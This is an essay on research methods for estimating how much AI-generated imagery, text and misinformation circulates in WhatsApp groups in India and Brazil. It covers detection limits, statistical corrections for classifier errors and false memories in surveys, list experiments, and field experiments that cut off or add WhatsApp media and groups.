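An image can also carry evidence of its origin that doesn't depend on how it looks. Some generators attach Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made. Some hide a watermark in the pixels, and many leave faint statistical traces as a side effect.

Little of this marking reliably survives being sent through WhatsApp. The app normally compresses a picture before sending it, which creates a new file without the attached record and blurs fine patterns in the pixels. A screenshot has no record of the original's history. Companies design watermarks to withstand some of this, but repeated cropping and recompression weaken them. People can also run versions of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 on their own computers and switch any marking off.

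Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos made with meta.ai, although the company sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. A picture could therefore go from Meta's generator to Meta's messaging app with no record of its origin to strip.

California's law also requires large AI providers to offer free detection tools. Indicator tested thirteen companies' tools and concluded that they needed work. Even good tools would be poorly suited to donated messages, because each usually detects only its own company's marks. A thorough check would therefore mean uploading private pictures to more than a dozen companies.

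A surviving watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered an image, but a missing one is almost no evidence that it didn't, so counting marked images gives only a minimum number of such images. In the Uttar Pradesh images, blurred faces may also have hidden some face swaps.

### Why there is no count of AI-written text

The 1.1% figure covers only still images, not video, voice notes or text. Text is the hardest of these to count. A forwarded 30-word message contains no visual evidence to inspect, and an AI-written one may differ from a human one only in having better punctuation. People also edit or translate a model's output, or paste a paragraph of it into their own writing.

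In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella looked for AI-written text among viral messages from a 2023 pilot in rural India and detected none. He suggests that either AI writing in Hindi was still at an early stage or nobody could tell it from human writing. The result would mean that there was little AI-written text only if the first explanation is correct.

The amount of AI-generated text is easier to estimate when the text is public and its author is known. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates to measure how much AI-generated text and imagery American campaigns produced from 2023 to 2025. They found that incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less of it than challengers' campaigns did.

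One general way to estimate AI text without judging single messages is to look at the frequency of words that language models overuse. If such a word appears in a share *q*ₕ of human texts and *q*ₐ of AI texts, and in a share *q* of the whole collection, then the AI share α is

**α = (q − qₕ) / (qₐ − qₕ)**

Suppose the word appears in 1% of human messages, 5% of AI messages and 1.4% of the whole collection. The estimated share of AI messages is then (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 10%. But if people had started using the word slightly more on their own, raising the true human rate to 1.2%, the estimate would drop to about 5%.

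That human rate is hard to estimate on WhatsApp. Messages are short and mix Hindi with English, and one popular forward, copied thousands of times, can shift a word's frequency. Messages from before 2022 could supply a baseline, though slang, news and group membership have changed since then. The method also estimates only the AI-written share of the whole collection. It can't identify which messages AI wrote, so researchers couldn't check how many of them were harmful.

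### What the AI images showed

Most of the AI images that Chauchard and Garimella found were harmless. The researchers classed 67% as phatic, meaning people send them to keep in touch rather than to share information. These include good-morning cards, pictures of gods and patriotic art. Another 23% were art or entertainment, 3.7% were explicitly political and 3.1% were partisan. About 1% were hate speech, and misinformation was rare.

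The collection held around 320 images per group. At 1.1%, an average group would have three or four AI-made images, and every eight groups would have one explicitly political AI image between them. Religious groups and groups supporting the ruling BJP or Hindu nationalism had about twice as many AI images as their share of the groups would predict, so some members saw more than this average suggests. Only about 45 AI images were partisan, and 84% of those favoured the BJP.

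These percentages describe the AI images that the procedure found, and the ones it missed may have been different. Photorealistic images are the hardest to detect and probably the most useful for deception. If 20% of the missed images were political instead of 3.7%, the political share of all AI images would rise to nearly 10%, since the missed images make up 0.4 of the 1.1 percentage points. Political AI images would still be about one in a thousand of all the images in the groups.

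"AI-made" and "harmful" are separate properties, and a study has to label both. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that people who work against disinformation in Taiwan and India had expected generative AI to be used mainly for deceptive pictures of candidates and events. They saw relatively few deepfakes and a much wider range of other uses, including low-quality or absurd "slop". In one Indian case, somebody had altered a globally popular AI image to emphasise events of concern to Indians.

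An image can also do harm without fooling anyone. The viral items in the 2023 pilot included an AI-generated video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Viewers who know the monk doesn't exist may still take in the message. A count restricted to deepfakes would omit this video, while a count of all AI-made content would not distinguish it from harmless items such as birthday cards.

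Much of the harmful material involved no AI. In 2024, fact-checkers quoted in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* said that most of the falsified election pictures and videos came from simple editing or false labels. *Images and misinformation in political groups* reports a similar pattern for 2019. As a rough comparison, coders judged 1.8% of images in the party workers' groups of 2019 to be hateful, while AI-made hate speech made up about 0.01% of images in the 2024 donations. The groups and coding rules differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

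Chauchard and Garimella also coded images for "production necessity", meaning whether making them required AI. This label is useful for the counterfactual, because if somebody could have made much the same picture with a photo editor, the harm might have occurred even without AI.

### Did looking artificial stop images from spreading?

AI images were less likely than other images to get WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. This may be because people distrust or dislike their glossy look, or because of the subjects they show. In a separate analysis of donations from the same state and year, Nemani and Garimella found that 0.67% of greeting images went viral, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of images about violence. If AI images are mostly greetings, they will spread less than average however they look. To test whether appearance matters, researchers would have to compare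 AI greetings with non-AI greetings, and AI political images with non-AI political images.

The 2023 pilot fits the explanation based on subject, though so few items can offer only weak support. Garimella examined more than 2,000 messages labelled "forwarded many times" that about 400 people had received between August and October of that year. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were AI-made. Because he looked only at viral messages, greetings had little chance of appearing. The AI-made items included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, as well as erotic and inspirational videos.

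An article on the election in Tech Policy Press gives different figures for the pilot, with 500 users, 1,858 viral messages and an AI share of 1%, or about 19 items. The difference matters little, because eleven AI items in 2,000 are statistically compatible with any true share from about 0.3% to 1%. The pilot's main weakness is its coverage. A recording could spread through a distant city without reaching donors in three villages, although Garimella argues that anything widely shared would have turned up in the sample.

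### How far to trust a label of "harmful"

Nemani and Garimella found that images and videos made up 56.3% of the 273,913 messages they analysed, and roughly 65% of the political content. Their dataset overrepresents viral messages, so the 56.3% is not an estimate for WhatsApp as a whole. But a study of text alone would miss most of the political content.

Forty annotators, recruited from the places where the donors lived, labelled 16,379 messages. At least three of them labelled each message after scrolling through the surrounding chat, and the majority decided each label. Agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.3 and 0.5 for most labels.

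Some of the disagreement was about values. Annotators treated as ordinary some messages that the researchers considered clearly hateful or clearly misinformation. Better instructions can't fully solve this, because people who have seen the same insult every week for years may stop noticing it, while its targets still notice. A study of anti-Muslim messages should therefore report Muslim annotators' labels as well as the majority label.

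A majority vote also doesn't show how close the decision was, because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote. Reporting both the majority and unanimous figures would give readers a range, like the one for false images in the party workers' groups.

AI models did worse on harm than on subject matter. Their F1 scores, out of 1, were as follows:

| Label | F1, original data | F1, rebalanced data |
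|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Hateful | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Misleading claim | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Casteist | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The scores in the last column come from classifiers trained with extra, artificial examples of the rarer labels. If any of those examples also entered the test data, the scores would overstate how well the classifiers do on real messages, where harmful content is rare. Rewriting the models' instructions with optimisation software brought no meaningful improvement.

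A model that overcounts misleading messages can have the same F1 score as one that undercounts them. For example, a model that finds 55% of misleading messages, but is correct in only 17% of its flags, has an F1 of 0.26 and reports more than three times the true number. If the two percentages are swapped, the F1 is the same but the model reports less than a third of the true number.

Researchers can correct a model's count if they know its error rates. With *f* for the share of messages flagged, *r* for recall and *e* for the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged,

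**true share = (f − e) / (r − e)**

If a model flags 8% of messages, with a recall of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, the true share is about 4.1%. If the false-alarm rate is 7% instead, the true share is only about 2.1%, so a difference of one percentage point in that rate cuts the estimate roughly in half.

The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of message that the model is used to count. Nemani and Garimella found that, for many labels, models detected harmful content more easily in viral messages than in others. Error rates measured on viral messages would therefore overstate the model's reliability on the other 99%. It is safer to have people label a random sample large enough to give the answer directly, and to use the model only to narrow the estimate or find examples.

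### Why fact-checkers report much higher shares

Published AI percentages for India run from under 1% to over 20%, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

| Source | Set counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella | Viral WhatsApp messages | August to October 2023 | Under 0.6% |
| Chauchard and Garimella | Images in donated WhatsApp groups | March to July 2024 | 0.7% detected, 1.1% corrected |
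| Project Shakti | Election stories that fact-checkers reviewed | 2024 | 2% |
| BOOM | Published fact-checks | 2024 | 8.35% |
| BOOM | Published fact-checks | 2025 | 20.5% |

Project Shakti was a Google-backed effort to monitor and fact-check election content. Its figure comes from Tech Policy Press. BOOM's figures cover the whole internet and every subject.

Selection can inflate the AI share of fact-checks, as it can the AI share of tips. If 0.9% of false images are AI-made, and fact-checkers are ten times as likely to write about an AI fake as about any other false image, 8% of their articles will be about AI fakes.

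Chowdhury counts 97 AI-related fact-checks by BOOM in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The number doubled from 2024 to 2025, but their share of all BOOM's fact-checks rose more, about two and a half times, because the total fell from about 1,290 (implied by the 2024 percentage) to 1,067. Had the total stayed the same, the 2025 share would have been 17% instead of 20.5%.

The 219 also vary greatly in seriousness. BOOM classed 78 as slop, such as pictures of foreign celebrities at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival, and a video of a 120-foot snake there. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians. Many of these followed India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025, and 22 of them targeted military leaders. Each item adds one to the total, although a deepfake of a military chief admitting to losses during a conflict could do far more damage than the snake video.

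### Since spring 2024

The 1.1% figure comes from a few months in one Indian state, and the conditions behind it have changed. Chauchard and Garimella attribute the low figure partly to how hard the tools were to use, the low cost of cheapfakes and people's suspicion of glossy pictures. All three explanations are probably weaker now. RNZ describes a web developer in the Philippines who used Google's image generator to make a fake photograph "for fun" and got more than a million views. In October 2026, Ahmed reported that Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, although it had done so in the spring.

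Recent Indian examples show AI in ordinary partisan use. K (2026), in *Fact-Check*, found that two viral images, supposedly of an opposition rally in Delhi, had both been created or edited with OpenAI's tools. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation*, from December 2026, opens with an AI video of Akhilesh Yadav, a leading opposition politician in Uttar Pradesh, dancing around a pole after losing the state's 2027 election. That election had not yet happened, so the video is ridicule rather than forgery. Neither example shows how common such material is in WhatsApp groups.

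No comparable count of messages seems to exist yet for the 2025 state election in Bihar or for Brazil's general election of October 2026. The closest substitute is a count of fact-checks. BOOM published 77 about the Bihar election, and 9 of them (12%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders, according to Chowdhury. Multiplying the 1.1% by the growth in the AI share of BOOM's fact-checks would give about 2.7% for 2025, but this assumes, without good reason, that WhatsApp messages changed at the same rate as BOOM's choice of articles.

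A repeat study would have to distinguish a rise in AI-made content from better detection. If researchers ran a 2026 detector only on 2026 messages and found that 3% were AI-made, part of the rise from 0.7% could come from the new detector. They should also run it on the 2024 images, and test it on fakes from current generators that have been sent through WhatsApp several times.

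## Asking people what they saw

Surveys can include people who have never written to a tipline and would refuse to donate their messages. They can also cover one-to-one chats, including any with AI agents. Respondents can report things that chats don't record, such as whether they opened a message, whom they told about it in person, or why they kept quiet.

Keeping quiet about politics seems to be common in Brazil. The research centre InternetLab and a partner organisation surveyed 3,113 people there between 20 November and 10 December 2024. Correio Braziliense's *Menos política em app de mensagem* (2025) reports that political discussion on messaging apps had become less frequent and that most people preferred to stay silent to keep the peace in the family. A researcher reading donated family chats from those weeks would have found few arguments, but couldn't have told whether relatives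 agreed or were avoiding the subject.

### Who answers

Most recent surveys on this subject use online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires. *Information Integrity* (2026), a survey by the Brazilian internet research centre Cetic.br, used a polling firm that contacted about 16,000 panel members in August and September 2025. Of these, 5,250 internet users aged 16 or over took part. The firm filled quotas for characteristics such as sex, age, education, region and social class.

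A quota sample is not random, so Cetic.br compared its respondents with those of a random household survey. It estimated each person's chance of being in the panel sample and weighted respondents by the inverse of that chance. The weights correct only for characteristics that both surveys recorded. If people who join panels follow the news more closely than others of the same age and education, the weights won't correct for that difference.

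An earlier edition of the InternetLab survey, *Os Vetores da Comunicação Política em Aplicativos de Mensagens* (2024), also used an online panel, with 3,183 interviews. It did not weight the responses because the sample already matched the population's proportions, and it reports a margin of error of three percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation and doesn't account for differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

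Door-to-door interviewers can reach people who read slowly or ration their mobile data. They are less suited to asking embarrassing questions, since few people will tell a stranger, perhaps with relatives listening, that they forwarded abuse about their neighbours. Letting respondents enter those answers on a tablet themselves restores some privacy.

### Asking about one particular message

The questionnaire in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* asks people how often they have received false or misleading messages on WhatsApp, and then how they knew. The first question can only count falsehoods that respondents noticed. A safer method is to show respondents a picture or play the start of a voice note, and ask whether they have come across it before. Respondents don't need to know that the item is false or that AI made it, but the researchers do.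 They therefore have to take items from tiplines, public groups or donated messages, and the survey will miss whatever is missing from those collections.

Respondents can also report who sent the item, which may affect how much they believe it. In interviews for *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), adults on low incomes consistently said they accepted forwards from close contacts without scrutiny. One said, "If a trusted friend sends something, then you act on it." The sender seems to matter in Brazil too, based on Cetic.br's figures. Among people who check information at least occasionally, 69% said they always or mostly do so when it comes from someone they don't know or trust. Among those who don't always check, 21% said one reason was that they trusted the sender.

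The type of chat is also worth recording, because a cousin's message in a family group may carry more weight than the same message in a group of 500. Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, surveyed 3,664 users in three countries and measured trust among group members separately from how actively people shared information. An analyst who doesn't separate the two might attribute an effect to a group's activity when it comes from its members' trust in one another.

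Asking whether the message had a "forwarded many times" label is less useful. *Misinformation on personal messaging*, a British survey, found that only about 10% of users understood WhatsApp's forwarding labels as the company intended. About half didn't remember seeing them, didn't know what they meant or were unsure.

Researchers should ask people what they did after seeing a message, and use experiments to test whether the message caused it. A parent can say whether their child had the measles vaccine more reliably than whether a voice note changed their mind. Surveys can also help explain why group members almost never corrected false items in the donated chats. In research by the Shorenstein Center (2020), users described sharing corrections on messaging apps as highly stressful and unusual. They were more likely to pass on a correction from a relative or close friend than one from an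 acquaintance.

### Invented rumours as a check on memory

People also remember seeing headlines that never existed. After the 2016 American presidential election, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, showed 15 headlines to each of about 1,200 people and asked which they recalled from before the vote. Some were false stories that had circulated widely, and others were placebos, false headlines the researchers had made up. About 15% of respondents recalled the average circulated story, and about 14% recalled the average placebo.

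The difference before rounding was 1.2 percentage points, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 2.9. Taking the 15% at face value would have overstated remembered exposure about twelvefold. Allcott and Gentzkow then used Facebook share counts to extend the result to all 156 false stories in their database, and estimated that the average adult saw and remembered about 1.1 of them. Researchers can't repeat that step for WhatsApp, which has no share counts for closed groups.

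Suppose 30% of respondents in a WhatsApp survey say they saw a real rumour, and 12% say they saw an invented one. Subtracting gives an estimate of 18% who actually saw the real rumour. This assumes that the two rumours are equally plausible, so that people who never saw the real one would claim to remember it as often as they claim to remember the invented one.

Simple subtraction is also slightly too severe, because it deducts false memories even from people whose memory is genuine. If *s* is the share who saw the rumour and remember it, and everyone else says yes at the false-memory rate *f*, then

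**reported share = s + (1 − s) × f**

and therefore

**s = (reported share − f) / (1 − f)**

With 30% and 12%, *s* is 20.5%. This excludes people who saw the rumour but forgot it. If only 60% of those who saw it remember it, then 34% saw it, more than the uncorrected 30%.

The result depends heavily on whether the placebo is a good match:

| False-memory rate for the real rumour | Saw it and remember | Saw it, if 60% remember |
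|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 44% |
| 12% | 20.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

If the real rumour sounds much more familiar than the invented one, all 30% could be false memories. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several invented rumours and asking people in a region the real rumour has not reached to rate how plausible each rumour sounds. Even then, the correction applies to the group as a whole and can't identify which respondents saw the real rumour.

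The placebo rate has its own sampling error. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) describes an experiment in Lahore, Pakistan, where about 96% of participants had WhatsApp. Before any training, the researchers asked whether people recalled an invented news item. In the three randomly assigned groups, 7.2%, 10.0% and 12.4% said yes. Using the lowest of these rates in the example would put *s* at 24.6%, and the highest would put it at 20.1%.

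Nobody can search the private chats of closed groups to confirm that an invented rumour never circulated there, a problem that Allcott and Gentzkow could largely avoid. If a similar rumour did circulate, part of the 12% is genuine memory and the correction removes too much. Field experiments that use memory for headlines as an outcome have the same problem.

For synthetic media, a fair placebo would be an unreleased clip the researchers made with similar tools. They should tell respondents afterwards that it was invented, especially if it concerns vaccines or a religious minority.

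### Short diaries

In a diary study, the same people answer a few questions every evening for a week or two, so they have to remember only one day at a time. By linking each person's answers, researchers can also distinguish how many people were exposed from how often each person was exposed, which a single survey does poorly.

For example, if 1,000 people keep a diary for 14 days and report a voice note about vaccines 560 times in total, the entries show how many people made those reports. It would be about 435 people if the reports fell at random, but it could be the same 100 people reporting repeatedly.

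Daily questions may make people more alert to rumours, or more inclined to look for them. To test this, researchers can start half the participants a week late and compare the two halves on the same date. If those in their second week report 50% more rumours than the newcomers, the diary is probably changing what people notice. Dropout is harder to fix, because busy people and those who see nothing interesting may stop first.

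Diaries suit conversations with AI agents because there is no picture or recording to show. Participants can report whether someone they had never met wrote to them about the election that day, and how many messages they exchanged, without having to guess whether it was a machine. The number of these conversations is a rough upper limit on those with agents posing as strangers, but it misses any agent that a participant took for an acquaintance.

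### Counting acts that people hide

In October 2026, Jornal de Brasília reported a survey in which 14% of voters in Brazil's Federal District said they share news they suspect is false (*Pesquisa indica que 14% dos eleitores do DF compartilha notícias com suspeita*). Fewer would admit to forwarding hateful content, so asking about it directly probably gives too low a figure.

A list experiment lets people answer without revealing what they did. Researchers show a random half of the sample four harmless acts, such as forwarding a joke or leaving a group. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as forwarding a message that urged people to boycott Muslim shops. Respondents say only how many of the acts they have done in the past month. The sensitive item should describe the message and avoid the word "hateful", because the annotators in Uttar Pradesh often disagreed about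 what was hateful.

**share who did it = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it**

If the averages are 1.92 and 1.80, the estimate is 12%.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless items add variation unrelated to the boycott message. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of one item, the 95% interval is 12% plus or minus 8.8 percentage points, or about 3% to 21%. A direct question to all 2,000 people, answered honestly, would have a margin of error of 1.4 points. The list would need about 76,000 respondents to match that precision.

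The list is worth using only when many people would lie if asked directly. If the true share is 12% and only 5% admit it, the direct question underestimates the share by seven points, which is more than the list's standard error of about 4.5. If 9% admit it, the error is only three points, and the direct question will usually be closer to the truth than the list.

*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes several ways to recover precision. Respondents can answer two lists, with half the sample seeing the sensitive item in the first list and the other half seeing it in the second. If the harmless counts on the two lists are unrelated, this cuts the standard error in the example from 4.5 to about 3.2 points. Researchers can also choose harmless items that seldom go together, such as working night shifts and being retired, so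 that most people's counts are similar. This also makes it rarer for every item on the list to apply to someone, in which case the count would reveal that the sensitive item does.

The paper's own method adds a direct question to the list. Anyone who admits the act counts as having done it, and the list is used only to estimate how many of the others did it. If 5% admit it and the list gives an estimate of 7.4% for the remaining 95%, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 7.4%, or about 12%. This assumes nobody admits to something they didn't do. The gain in precision is small when few people admit the act.

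### Where "75% of Indians" came from

Surveys that ask people directly about deepfakes have produced some high figures. Kohlman (2024) wrote in *Indian Voters Inundated with Deepfakes During the Largest Democratic Exercise* that more than 75% of Indians saw political deepfakes in the 2024 general election and that nearly one in four believed AI-generated content was real. The article appeared on the website of Blackbird.AI, which sells tools for tracking online narratives.

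The figures match a survey by the security software company McAfee, which asked about something else. McAfee did the research in January and February 2024, according to Firstpost's *Over 75% of Indians exposed to deepfake videos* (2024), before voting began on 19 April. The 75% were people who said they had come across any deepfake in the previous 12 months, political or not. BOOM's *Nearly 1 In 4 Indians Encounter Political Deepfakes* reports that 22% had recently seen a political deepfake that they "later discovered to be fake". Odisha TV's *1 in 4 Indians came across political content* adds that the survey's 7,000 respondents came from around the world, so the Indian sample was smaller.

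Kohlman's version therefore referred to political deepfakes seen during the election, whereas the survey covered deepfakes of every kind seen in the year before it was taken. It also left out that the people in the 22% had later found out they were looking at a fake.

### Fakes that nobody noticed

Even the correct figure can't measure exposure, because someone who watched a political deepfake and never found out has nothing to report. Digital Terminal's *McAfee Research Reveals 1 in 4 Indians Encounter Political Deepfakes* (2024) says the true number is likely to be much higher, partly because many people can't tell real from fake. But the same people may also mistake genuine recordings for fakes, particularly when a recording embarrasses a politician they support.

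McAfee's 22% may therefore mix correct detections with false alarms, as an AI model's flags do. Very different situations can produce the same figure:

| Saw a political deepfake | Share of them who recognised it (*r*) | Share of everyone else who mistook a genuine item for one (*m*) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 22% |

In the United States, 23% of respondents said they had come across a political deepfake that they later found to be fake, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes* (2024). The similar figures in the two countries might mean that exposure was about the same, or that about the same share of people say yes to such a question. Asking about an invented deepfake as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

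Newer surveys have the same limitation. Cetic.br found that 41% of Brazilian internet users reported daily contact with deepfakes on messaging apps or social networks, but it warns in a footnote that this measures whether people recognize deepfakes, not how widely deepfakes circulate. Among people aged 60 or over, 16% reported contact several times a day, compared with 22% of all users. Older people may see fewer deepfakes or notice fewer of those they see.

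McAfee (2026) reports that Indians encounter an average of four deepfakes a day, and 41% of respondents said they see them on WhatsApp. More than a third said they weren't confident they could identify a deepfake scam. The average covers all platforms, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding that about 1% of images in donated WhatsApp groups were AI-made in 2024, but it isn't evidence that the share has risen.

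A survey could estimate *r* and *m* by testing respondents on real and synthetic clips. Asking respondents how confident they feel could not replace the test, because Cetic.br found no correlation between people's confidence and their score when they sorted true claims from false ones. The correction would be as sensitive to small errors as the one for an AI model's count. In the second row of the table, raising *m* from 20% to 21% while the reported share stays at 22% would cut estimated exposure from 10% to about 5%. People may also be more suspicious during a test than when a relative sends them a voice note.

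## Measuring the effect of messaging apps in field experiments

A survey can estimate how many people saw a rumour, but it can't easily show how the rumour affected them. Comparing heavy WhatsApp users with people who hardly use it doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose 40% of heavy users believe a false story about voting machines, compared with 20% of light users. WhatsApp might have doubled belief in the story, or it might have had no effect. Suppose also that people who distrust the authorities make up three quarters of heavy users but only a quarter of light users. If 50% of distrustful people and 10% of everyone else believe the story, the rates will be 40% and 20% even if WhatsApp has no effect.

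Following the same people over time only partly solves this. *Don't Talk to Strangers*, a two-wave survey of Brazilian internet users, found a strong relationship between taking part in WhatsApp groups with strangers and becoming more misinformed about COVID-19. But someone already losing faith in doctors may seek out such groups, and might have become more misinformed even without them.

A field experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who changes their use of the app. With enough participants, both halves of the sample will contain similar numbers of distrustful people, so any later difference in beliefs that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change. Researchers can do this without data from Meta, as long as they have people willing to change a setting, some proof that they did, and a survey afterwards.

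### Three weeks without pictures or videos

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Earlier researchers had paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts, but few Brazilians would agree to give up WhatsApp, because they also use it to talk to their families, do business and pay bills. Those who agreed would be unusual. Ventura and colleagues therefore cut off only pictures, videos and audio, the main ways viral rumours spread on the app.

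The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (2023), an earlier presentation of the study, reports that they invited 1,135 people, of whom 773 enrolled and 732 finished. From 15 September, the treatment group switched off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any media for three weeks. The control group did the same for only three days. Everyone had therefore agreed to the same kind of task, although the control group's three days slightly reduced the contrast between the groups. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage figures, which would show if they had kept downloading videos but not if they had watched them on a relative's phone.

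A few days after the vote, participants saw eight headlines and said whether they had come across each one before and whether it was true. Four were true stories from mainstream media, and four were false rumours that fact-checkers had covered during the experiment. One rumour claimed that a ballot would be annulled if it had a vote for president but was blank for every other office.

The treatment group remembered 0.38 standard deviations fewer of the false rumours. If the standard deviation was one headline, the average person in the group remembered 0.38 fewer of the four rumours. Part of the drop could come from guessing, because people who have spent three weeks avoiding media may assume they can't have seen a rumour. Including invented headlines in the list would have tested this. If the treatment group also claimed to remember fewer of those, some of its answers would be guesses.

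Recall of true headlines also fell, but by considerably less. In their presentation, Ventura and colleagues conclude that WhatsApp brings voters misinformation "at a higher rate" than true news. But the gap could also arise because people who miss a true story about fuel prices on WhatsApp can still see it on television, whereas a rumour may have few other ways to reach them. The result shows that rumours depended more on WhatsApp than news did, which could be true even if WhatsApp carried fewer rumours than news.

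On average, the treatment group was no better at judging which headlines were true. It was also no less polarised in its feelings towards Lula or Bolsonaro voters, its willingness to engage with them, or its views on issues such as abortion and gun control.

The average effect on accuracy combines opposite changes in two groups. People who had previously received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours when they avoided media, while those who rarely received it became worse. One possible reason is that heavy recipients lost mostly rumours, while light recipients lost news and corrections. Heavy recipients matter more for estimating harm because they account for a larger share of exposures. But *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) lists this comparison among the analyses the team had not registered in advance,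 and splitting 732 people into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely. The result is not a reliable estimate of the effect on heavy recipients, but it is a good reason to recruit more of them next time.

### Three countries and a time limit

The follow-up took place before three elections in 2024. Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, enrolled 2,426 people, of whom 2,220 finished (653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil). One treatment arm avoided media for four weeks, as in the first experiment, and another limited its total time on WhatsApp. Each treatment arm had its own control group, which did the same for three days.

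The preprint of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the daily time limit as ten minutes, but Ventura and Tucker (2025) give it as five in *Deactivation Experiments*. *Reducing Social Media Usage* won a best-paper award from the Midwest Political Science Association, according to the University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA*, but no journal seems to have published it yet.

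The results were similar to those from 2022. Participants in the treatment arms saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but also less political news. Their accuracy and political attitudes did not change. The one exception in early results from India and South Africa was an effect on identity-based prejudice in India. With so many outcomes, it could easily be due to chance, and the later summary reports no shift in attitudes. Still, hostility between religious groups is among the more plausible harms of messages shared in Indian chat groups, so it deserves a separate estimate in the final paper.

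Participants in the treatment arms also reported feeling better, especially if they spent the freed time offline. Some of this improvement could come from being paid more rather than from using WhatsApp less. Ventura reports that everyone could earn $15 for surveys and screenshots, and that people in the treatment arms who followed the rules received another $45.

### Adding people to party groups

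Researchers can also add a messaging group to people's phones instead of taking something away. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, did this before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, India, using groups that the two main parties had set up. Each of the 3,056 people who took the first survey saw a link to a group run by one of the parties, chosen at random. The 1,491 who clicked it were then randomly assigned to join the party's group, a copy that contained only party officials' posts, or no group. Carney had told them before they clicked that they might not be placed in a group.

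Randomising after the click greatly reduced the sample the experiment needed. If Carney had randomised first, about half of those offered a group would never have joined, which would have halved the average effect. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the share who join, so Carney would have needed about four times as many people to detect the same effect.

Members of the full groups became about 0.17 standard deviations better at telling true headlines from false ones. Most of the gain was greater confidence in true stories about the party whose group they had joined. They did not become more willing to believe false stories about it, so they seem to have learned something rather than just become more credulous. This fits the Brazilian result, in which people who gave up media also missed news. But party officials ran these groups, and Carney warns that misinformation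 may be more common in political groups run by individuals, in non-political groups and in private chats.

The groups also moved members slightly towards the party that ran them, by 0.07 standard deviations on average and 0.20 among people who had been neutral. Whether this is polarisation depends on the definition. According to the subheading of Carney's *How does social media influence democracy?* (2022), the groups may increase "polarisation in political preferences", but the article reports no evidence of greater hostility towards opponents. Outside an experiment, people mostly join groups of parties they already lean towards. If those groups push some moderates left and others right, preferences spread apart even if nobody comes to dislike the other side more.

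Conversation among members seems to have mattered, since the officials' posts alone had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. Officials wrote only about seven of the roughly 114 posts a day in the full groups. Carney also measured attention by posting "good morning" pictures and checking who had seen them. Participants in the full groups saw 28% of these within 48 hours, compared with 23% in the copies. If people looked at other posts about as often, counting every message that arrived in those groups as an exposure would overstate exposure more than threefold.

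### How much a null result excludes

"No significant effect" can mean that an effect is close to zero or that the experiment was too small to find it. The confidence interval shows which. These 95% intervals for the full groups in Tamil Nadu follow from the standard errors Carney reports:

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the headline quiz | +0.82 points | +0.18 to +1.45 |
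| Preference for the assigned party | +0.07 SD | 0.00 to +0.15 |
| Feelings towards the parties' supporters | −0.01 SD | −0.12 to +0.11 |
| Voted for the assigned party | +2.4 percentage points | −4.7 to +9.5 |

The third result is moderately informative, since it makes a large rise in hostility unlikely. The fourth is much less informative. The data are compatible with a campaign losing four points by adding people to groups, and also with it gaining nine, which would be enough to win many elections. Carney did not design the study to detect effects on voting.

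A similar calculation gives a rough idea of what the Brazilian experiment could detect. If its 732 participants were split evenly, the confidence interval would extend about 0.145 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, or somewhat less after adjusting for participants' earlier answers. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, the estimate would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. Ventura and Tucker call their study "low-powered".

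The limits are wider still for the per-exposure effect, because the experiment removed only some exposures. To convert one into the other, divide the change in belief by the change in exposure:

**effect per exposure = change in belief / change in exposure**

If avoiding media cut the number of false rumours each person had seen by 0.38 and left belief in them unchanged, with an interval of 0.145 headlines either way, the upper limit on the effect of seeing one rumour would be 0.145/0.38, or about 0.38. The null result therefore can't rule out that seeing a rumour makes a person 38 percentage points more likely to believe it. This calculation assumes that the rumours people remembered were the ones they saw, and that losing news and other content had no separate effect on belief. Even so, it shows that a null average does not mean the rumours were harmless to those who saw them.

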